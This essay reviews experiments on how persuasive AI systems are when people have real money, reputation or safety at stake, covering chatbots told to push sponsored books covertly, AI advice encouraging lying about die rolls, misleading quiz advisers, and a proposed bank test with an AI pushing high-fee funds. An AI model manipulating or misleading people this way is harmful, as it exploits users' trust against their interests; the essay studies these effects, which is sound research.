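| Program with assigned values | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| Person with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| Person with own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

When researchers assign values to the target, a policy question has a correct answer, so they can tell whether the persuader led the target into a mistake. The persuader also can't openly win the target over to different values, at least if the target sticks to the assigned role. But assigned values remove much of what makes policy matter to people. Someone who is really afraid of unsafe AI has reasons to resist persuasion that someone pretending to be afraid lacks. In the older studies of involvement, people whose own values were at stake were harder to persuade.

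Persuasion was, if anything, more successful in the third experiment, when people acted on their own values. Moore and colleagues mention bonuses only for the persuaders in that experiment, but they also changed whose values the targets followed and recruited different people. The result therefore doesn't show that removing the dollar made targets easier to persuade. It is also noisy, since the 94% comes from only 18 games.

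The dollar also seems to have been a weak incentive. In 182 of the 366 completed games in the second experiment, the target's choice before any persuasion was not the best one for her assigned values. The researchers excluded those games, leaving 184.

It isn't even clear that following the persuader cost the targets money. Their average bonus was only 9 cents, which suggests that the researchers paid them only for the choice that was best given all nine facts. If so, a target earned nothing whether she stuck with C or switched to A. Persuasion might have taken away her chance to discover B, but it didn't take away a dollar that she would otherwise have won.

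Moore and colleagues also calculated what the program would have chosen given the same conversations. When values were hidden, o3 persuaded 51% of people, but its messages would have persuaded the program only 2% of the time. One reason is that the program kept its original choice when two proposals looked equally good, whereas people could switch. Moore and colleagues suggest that some people switched to suit the persuader when doing so seemed to cost them nothing. The instructions had also told people to listen to the other player. An accuracy bonus may therefore not prevent polite agreement when the options look equally likely to earn it.

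### A book or a dollar

Shopping experiments put people in a more familiar position. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) invited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one to receive. The catalogue held 5,495 real titles with an average price of $7.40. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, without telling most participants. One group used an ordinary search page, and the others asked a chatbot running on one of five leading AI models.

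| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search page that listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that showed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

The chatbots rarely made false claims. Shoppers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot added caveats about the other books or described them flatly, although this correlation doesn't prove that the caveats caused the choice. Faint praise for a rival book is hard to check, as is a misleading account that uses true figures about a fund.

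After choosing a book, people could keep it or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues infer that the chatbots had convinced people, because those who had only gone along with a chatbot would readily have taken the $1.

But most people in every group swapped their book. About two-thirds gave up a book with an average price of over $7 for $1, and in a pilot nearly everyone took $2. Most of them can't have cared much which book they got, so they had little reason to resist the chatbot. With about 400 people in each group, the study could also have missed a difference of several percentage points in how many kept their book.

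Combining the two decisions gives a better idea of how many people backed the chatbot's choice with money. If 35% of people kept their book whether or not it was sponsored, about 21% of those who met the persuasive chatbot chose a sponsored book and gave up a dollar to keep it, compared with 8% of those who used the search page. The effect would be about 14 percentage points rather than 39. This is only a rough estimate because Salvi and colleagues don't say whether people who chose sponsored books were more or less likely to keep them.

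The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and let people decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups with a persuasive chatbot and by 1 point in the search group. The 5-point drop was roughly one in seven of those who had first kept their book. Those who changed their minds may have felt cheated, since the book was the same as before.

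Following the chatbot's advice also wasn't necessarily a mistake. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were as good as the rest on average. A test of bad advice would need the chatbot to promote books that were overpriced or that readers disliked. Participants also expected to receive books, but the researchers found out after the experiment that they couldn't deliver them and paid people the price in cash instead.

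### When following bad advice pays

Advice to lie can also earn the listener money. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2024), people rolled a die and reported the result, and could earn more by lying. Before reporting, some read advice from a person or an AI that encouraged honesty or dishonesty, and others read no advice. The researchers told everyone in advance that one participant in ten would be paid for the task.

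*The corruptive force of AI-generated advice*, a 2021 paper, used much the same design. Two players reported a roll in turn, and each received 50 cents per point if their numbers matched, or nothing if they didn't. A first player who rolled a 2 and reported a 6 could therefore raise both payments from $1 to $3 if the partner also reported a 6.

Leib and colleagues found that advice to be dishonest, which earned people money if they followed it, made them more dishonest. Advice to be honest, which cost them money if they followed it, didn't make them more honest. The pattern was the same for human and AI advice, and telling people that an AI had written the advice made no difference.

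Self-interest is only one possible explanation. Everyone has already heard that lying is wrong, so advice to be honest may add little, whereas advice to lie could give people an excuse they were looking for. People also don't always act in their self-interest, since they gave up part of their bonus when Claude asked them to donate to Save the Children. Even so, the result is a reason to consider which choice the money favors, as well as how much is at stake.

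The direction also has to be visible to the target. The next table compares the experiments on this point.

| What the persuader wanted | Effect on the target's money | Could the target tell? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong quiz answer | Less chance of £10 | Only by spotting the lie | Accuracy fell by 15 pp |
| A right quiz answer | More chance of £10 | Only by recognising the truth | Accuracy rose by 12 pp |
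| A lie about a die roll | Higher pay | Yes | More dishonesty |
| The truth about a die roll | Lower pay | Yes | No more honesty |

Victims of investment fraud expect to gain from following the advice, like people tempted to lie about a die roll, but following it costs them money, as a wrong answer did in the quiz. None of these experiments reproduces that combination with a stake large enough to tempt anyone. Google DeepMind's investment task did promise people a gain, but the bet it offered was a good one.

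### A missed bonus and an empty account

Quiz takers who miss a £10 prize still get the £5 they were promised, so they lose nothing they were counting on unless they were sure of winning. People generally mind losing money they already have more than missing out on the same amount, so they might check advice about their savings more carefully than advice about a quiz. An experiment in which targets can only miss a bonus doesn't test the effect of that extra caution, or of the fear of loss that a persuader could exploit.

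The quiz also forced people to pick an answer, whereas the film studies by Marcoccia and colleagues let them decline. Researchers could go further by paying people £20 for a job and, a week later, inviting them to risk some of it on a quiz with an adviser who might be lying. Each correct answer would add £2, each wrong one would take £2 away, and declining would cost nothing. If people could also search the web or phone a friend, the experiment would show whether the prospect of losing their own wages leads them to check the advice. An ethics committee might well object to letting an AI talk people out of money they had earned. Repaying all the losses afterwards would solve that problem only if no participant guessed beforehand that they would be repaid.

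## Evidence where money, reputation or safety was really at risk

Even with an unlimited budget, researchers couldn't ethically put people's savings at risk. Akbulut and colleagues cite the Belmont Report, a 1979 American statement of ethical principles for research on people, as their reason for not causing real harm. A persuasion experiment with heavy losses would break those principles whenever the persuader succeeded. If an AI talked fifty people into a bad investment, the researchers would have caused the losses they wanted to prevent.

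Consent only partly solves the problem. Researchers normally have to explain the risks beforehand, and participants who know that an AI may mislead them about their money will be wary.

To study real risk, some researchers have worked with companies whose customers already have money at stake. Others have let people use their own bank accounts while secretly protecting them, or have staged dangers that only look real. But a company has little reason to run a version with nothing at stake for comparison, and participants in a university study may assume the university will keep them safe.

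### Other people's passwords and one's own

The most direct test of the stakes question concerns bank passwords. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, asked 67 customers of one bank to look up information on its website, in a classroom building at Harvard. Twenty-eight used their own accounts. The other 39 played a doctor and used a test account, and 20 of them also read that the doctor wanted to keep the password safe.

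As people worked through the tasks, the researchers made the site look more and more like a forgery. They first removed the padlock and "https" that indicate a secure connection, then the picture the bank uses to show each customer that the site is genuine. Finally, they replaced the login page with a full-page warning that recommended closing the site.

The connection was in fact secure throughout. Under a strict rule, the researchers could deceive people only by making them think they were less safe than they were.

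| Sign of danger | Role players who entered the password | People with their own account who entered it |
|---|---|---|
| No padlock or "https" | 36 of 36 | 27 of 27 |
| Missing picture | 35 of 35 | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Full-page warning | 22 of 35 (63%) | 8 of 22 (36%) |

The totals shrink because Schechter and colleagues left out people whose behaviour they couldn't confirm.

At the full-page warning, role players took the risk more often than people using their own accounts, by 27 percentage points with a margin of error of about 26. That gap also depends on combining the two groups of role players. The fairest comparison uses only the role players who received no extra instruction about security. Of those 18, 10 (56%) entered the password. Their rate was 19 points higher than that of people using their own accounts, a difference that could be due to chance.

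The result also depends on how three people who used their own accounts are counted. They reported entering their passwords, but the software had recorded nothing. Schechter and colleagues excluded them and suspect that they may not have entered their passwords. If all three had, the gap between role players and people using their own accounts would again be about 19 points, and chance could explain it.

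With those reservations, the study supports the view that tests without stakes overstate how easily people can be deceived. But the stakes made a clear difference only when the danger was almost impossible to miss. Nobody stopped because the padlock was gone, and 23 of 25 people entered their own passwords without seeing their picture, although the bank had repeatedly told customers not to. This fits the idea that having something to lose protects people more from crude lies than from skilful ones.

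The warning page can also be seen as persuasion, since it urged people to close the site. Everyone in the final comparison had entered a password when only the padlock was missing. By the time they had seen the warning, 37% of the role players had stopped, compared with 64% of the people using their own accounts. Role playing therefore made the forgery look more effective, and the warning less effective, than they would be with real accounts.

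Someone with savings to protect may be harder to interest in a doubtful fund than a role player, but easier to alarm with a fraudster's warning that her account has been broken into. A low-stakes test of AI persuasion might therefore overstate the danger from a chatbot that promises high returns and understate the danger from one that pretends to be the bank's security department.

Patrick (2007), in *Commentary on Research on New Security Indicators*, argues that the experiment exaggerated how careless people are, even with their own accounts. The flyers had invited people to "help make online banking better", and anyone who refused to log in couldn't finish the tasks. Participants also tend to obey researchers, and those in this experiment had already logged in despite milder signs of danger before they saw the warning.

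The study may also have missed cautious people. Three people refused to sign the consent form because they were concerned about their banking data, and five more said they couldn't remember their login details. Patrick suspects that some of the five were making an excuse, though a reviewer of the original paper replied that he forgets passwords all the time.

Role players were also under pressure to finish the tasks, so that pressure can't easily explain why they took more risks. But because of it, probably fewer than 36% of people would ignore such a warning at home. Persuasion experiments have a similar problem, because talking to the AI is the task that people are paid to complete. Patrick recommends hiding the risky step inside another task, such as drawing up an investment plan that requires a bank balance.

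### Mazes, smoke and a robot that makes mistakes

Physical danger is harder to fake than a suspicious website. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* is blunt about the dilemma.

That 2022 paper points out that people who believe a staged emergency is real may panic and hurt themselves, while people who don't believe it will produce data of doubtful value. Participants also know they are in an experiment, so it is hard to convince them that the emergency is real.

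For *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) ran two experiments online, which avoided physical danger. People had to find their way out of a simulated office building twice, and each time they chose whether a robot should guide them. Some got a robot that went straight to the exit, while others got one that wandered for 90 seconds or stopped in the wrong place.

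In one experiment, 106 people were told that they could earn a $1 bonus in each round and that it would begin to shrink after 30 seconds, but the researchers paid everyone in full. In the other, 129 people read that they should act as they would in a real emergency, and that they would "survive" only if they got out within a minute.

Among people who had used the robot in the first round, 83% of those with a good robot chose it again when money was at stake, compared with 70% of those with a bad one. In the imaginary emergency, the figures were 97% and about 50%. A failure therefore reduced use of the robot by 13 percentage points when money was at stake and by more than 45 in the imaginary emergency, a statistically significant difference.

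People may not have cared much about the dollar. Only about half of the participants in the first experiment ranked money as their main motive, and several kept using a bad robot out of curiosity. Robinette and colleagues concluded that a bonus may be a poor substitute for danger. People apparently took an imaginary threat to life more seriously than a small sum they believed was real. Similarly, in the Nairobi gambling experiment, large imaginary prizes were in some ways a better guide than small real ones.

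The team then staged a fire in a real building, an experiment published as *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), 42 volunteers followed a robot to a conference room without knowing the study's true purpose. For some, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled there. For several others, it stopped, and a researcher said it had broken down.

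While the volunteers were reading an article behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot pointed them towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. Robinette reported that all of them followed it, even when it had performed badly earlier.

| | Maze with a bonus | Maze as an emergency | Staged fire |
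|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 106 online workers | 129 online workers | 42 volunteers, mostly students |
| Apparent stake | Up to $1 a round | Imaginary survival | Escape from a smoky building |
| Robot's mistake | While guiding people out | While guiding people out | On the way to a meeting room |
| The decision | Whether to request a guide | Whether to request a guide | Which way to go, with the robot pointing |
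| A known way out | No | No | Yes, but through smoke |
| Used or followed the robot after a mistake | 70% | About 50% | All, by Robinette's account |

People were less forgiving of the robot in an imaginary online emergency than when a dollar was at stake, but they became more forgiving when the emergency involved smoke and an alarm. The results therefore don't rise or fall steadily with the apparent danger. Anyone relying on the online emergency alone would have badly underestimated how many people would follow an unreliable robot through a real building.

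Fear may have made the volunteers in the staged fire easier to lead. The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure, which would fit the eyewitness experiment, where people relied more on others when a hard task mattered to them. But the volunteers also had a sensible reason to follow the robot. The familiar route was full of smoke, the robot was pointing away from it, and getting lost on the way to a meeting didn't mean the robot would point people the wrong way in a fire.

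Stronger evidence of misplaced trust comes from a variation in which the robot made obvious mistakes during the fire itself. People began to question the robot, but some still followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

The experiment also had no group that faced the same choice without smoke or an alarm, so the results don't show how many people would have followed the robot simply because it was there and the researchers had provided it.

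A later study casts some doubt on physical danger as the explanation. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes a virtual-reality copy of an earlier evacuation in a real building. In both versions, a fire alarm sounded while people were reading, and a robot tried to lead them to a distant exit instead of a familiar one nearby. People's choice of exit, evacuation time and trust in the robot were similar in both.

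The match between behaviour in virtual reality and in the real building suggests that a simulation can predict behaviour well if it reproduces the decision closely. The online mazes changed the decision as well as the danger, which may be why they predicted behaviour in the staged fire so poorly. The match may also mean that a real building, where a fire could burn people, adds little to how they respond. But participants may have felt safe in both versions, or caught up in both.

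### Debts that people really owed

Debt collection involves real stakes because borrowers have to pay with their own money. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that uses both people and AI to phone borrowers who have missed a payment. The average overdue amount was 1,128 yuan, or about $160.

The lender ran a randomised experiment on borrowers who were late for the second time and still owed more than 300 yuan (about $42). Half got calls only from people, while the rest got calls from the AI until the fifth day after the due date and from people after that. The table shows how much less the lender collected from the group that began with the AI, as a share of the overdue amount. The researchers gave later payments slightly less weight, so 100 yuan paid a month late counts as about 98.

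| Days overdue | Shortfall in the group that began with AI |
|---|---|
| 2 (first day of calls) | 9 pp |
| 5 (last day of AI calls) | 12 pp |
| 10 | 2 pp |
| 30 | 0.8 pp |
| 360 | 0.7 pp |

Borrowers who owed 300 yuan or less usually heard only from the AI. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below and just above that limit and estimated that permanently assigning a debt to the AI reduced repayment by 9 percentage points after a month and 5 after a year.

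AI was more persuasive than elite debaters and professional canvassers in the low-stakes experiments, but less persuasive than ordinary call-centre staff with these borrowers. If the only difference were that the borrowers had their own money at stake, this would be strong evidence that tests with sliders and £1 bonuses overstate how persuasive AI is.

But the AI was also much weaker. It sorted the borrower's replies into seven categories and responded from a script, in a voice easy to recognise as synthetic. Its calls lasted 28 seconds on average, compared with about ten minutes for a typical conversation in the Save the Children experiment. One set of upgrades in 2021 raised the amount it collected in the first days by 3 points, so a modern language model might well close much of the gap.

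Human callers also phoned more often, but this seems to explain only a small part of their advantage. Choi and colleagues estimate that the AI's longer gaps between calls account for about 1.7 points of its 9-point shortfall on the first day.

The comparison leaves out borrowers who got no calls, so it measures how far the AI fell behind people but not how much either persuaded them. The AI may have been fairly effective even though it did worse than people. Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which automated reminders reduced serious arrears.

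Differences between borrowers are a better clue about stakes, because the lender used the same AI for everyone. In the randomised experiment, the AI's initial shortfall was generally larger when more money was overdue, even as a share of the amount. Among small debts, its long-run shortfall was greatest for borrowers with poor credit scores, who probably found it hardest to pay. It was only about 2 points for those with good scores. Choi and colleagues think that reliable borrowers mostly need a reminder, which an AI can give, while the others need persuading.

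This suggests that AI may become less persuasive relative to people as a request becomes more painful to meet. But debt size wasn't random, and people with large debts or poor credit differ from others in many other ways. Some may have needed to explain a problem too complicated for a scripted caller to handle.

AI may also be better at selling people something they want than at persuading them to make a sacrifice. Choi and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Luo and others in which AI callers offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal. The AI sold as well as proficient human staff, but its success rate fell by 80% if it began by disclosing that it was an AI. The debt collector's voice also revealed from the start that it was an AI, which may explain its worse results better than the type of request does. That can't be the whole explanation, though, since people in the £97 donation experiment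 knew their adviser was an AI and still found it convincing.

Repaying a debt also differs from giving money away, because borrowers who paid avoided late fees and damage to their credit records, and most people feel they ought to pay what they owe. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI could persuade people to make a payment that they neither owe nor benefit from.

The follow-up in Choi and colleagues' study is more informative than anything in the donation studies. Borrowers whom the AI called for the first four days had still repaid slightly less after a year of human calls, and they were 2.3 percentage points more likely to miss their next payment. Borrowers whose first call came at a weekend or from an inexperienced caller also paid less at first, but they caught up almost completely. A test that ends a few minutes after the conversation would miss this kind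 of resentment. Choi and colleagues caution that even the least effective human callers were much better than the AI, so an equally bad human caller might have done the same damage.

### Promises, parents and colleagues

Debt collection also puts people's reputations at risk. When customers of the Chinese lender registered, they named two emergency contacts, typically parents or colleagues, whom callers could phone about an unpaid debt. Until April 2022, human callers phoned these contacts far more often than the AI did, and the AI's shortfall after four days was 13.3 points. The lender then banned such calls in the first few days, and the shortfall dropped to 9.4 points.

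The drop suggests that some borrowers had paid because a parent or colleague might find out. But the drop was measured by comparing two periods, and the lender had improved its AI during the earlier one, which could explain part of the change.

Reputation may also matter within the call, since people don't like to break their word to someone. Borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to the AI than to a human caller, and those who did promise were also less likely to keep their word. Borrowers who made a promise to a human were 25 points more likely to pay that day than those who spoke to a human and made no promise, compared with a difference of 13 points for the AI. Borrowers chose whether to promise, so these gaps partly reflect who was going to pay anyway. They do fit other research cited by Choi and colleagues, in which people minded behaving badly less in front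 of a machine than in front of a person.

If that is right, experiments on opinions could overstate how well AI persuades compared with people in situations that involve shame. A participant who rates his opinion on a slider hasn't promised anyone anything, so a human persuader gains little from being someone he would hate to let down. A human does have that advantage over an AI when asking a debtor to keep a promise, but an AI's threat to tell his employer about the debt doesn't depend on it.

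In these examples, people protect their reputation by doing what the caller wants. They may respond quite differently when agreeing could embarrass them. An accountant who repeats a chatbot's false claim to clients could lose their trust, so she has a reason to check it first. We can't tell from the lender's data whether she would. Signing a petition by name, as people did in the British experiments, is a weak test of this because few signatories risk much by being associated with tree protection.

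Researchers could test the accountant's case without damaging anyone's career. They could ask accountants to judge claims after talking to an AI that sometimes misleads them, and tell a random half that a professional newsletter will publish their answers with their names. If the researchers never published the answers, those accountants would be safer than they thought, which would follow the rule from the bank study. Giving some people in each half a neutral chat instead would show whether the threat of publication changed the AI's effect or only made everyone more cautious.

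### A field comparison with people's own savings

A similar approach could work with savings. A bank could recruit customers with at least £3,000 in an account who agree to unannounced fraud tests over the following six months. It would give a random half an investment offer that appears to involve their own savings. The other half would consider the same offer using an imaginary account with the same balance.

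Within each half, some customers would talk to an AI that recommends a fund with very high fees, while the rest would read the offer and chat with the AI about a neutral topic. The AI would appear to belong to an unknown investment firm, so that people wouldn't rely on their trust in the bank. Everyone would have a week to decide and could search the web, phone the bank or ask a relative. If anyone tried to transfer real savings, the bank would block the payment and explain the test.

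Suppose that 5% of customers in both control groups accept the offer, and that the AI raises this to 20% when the savings are imaginary but only 12.5% when they are real. An experiment with about 2,000 customers would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The bank would also need to vary what the AI tells people. It could give some customers a false claim that a quick search would expose, others true figures presented in a misleading way, and others a warning that their savings are unsafe where they are now. Testing all three would take about 6,000 customers.

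The bank password study suggests that if people's real savings were at stake, the false claim would be less persuasive and the warning more so, while the misleading account could become either more or less persuasive. The bank should also record who searched for the firm and who asked for advice.

Customers who agree to fraud tests are probably less anxious about their money than those who refuse, and knowing that a test is coming would make them more alert than usual. Spreading the tests over several months should reduce that alertness. The bank could check how much remains by comparing customers tested in the first month with those tested in the sixth.
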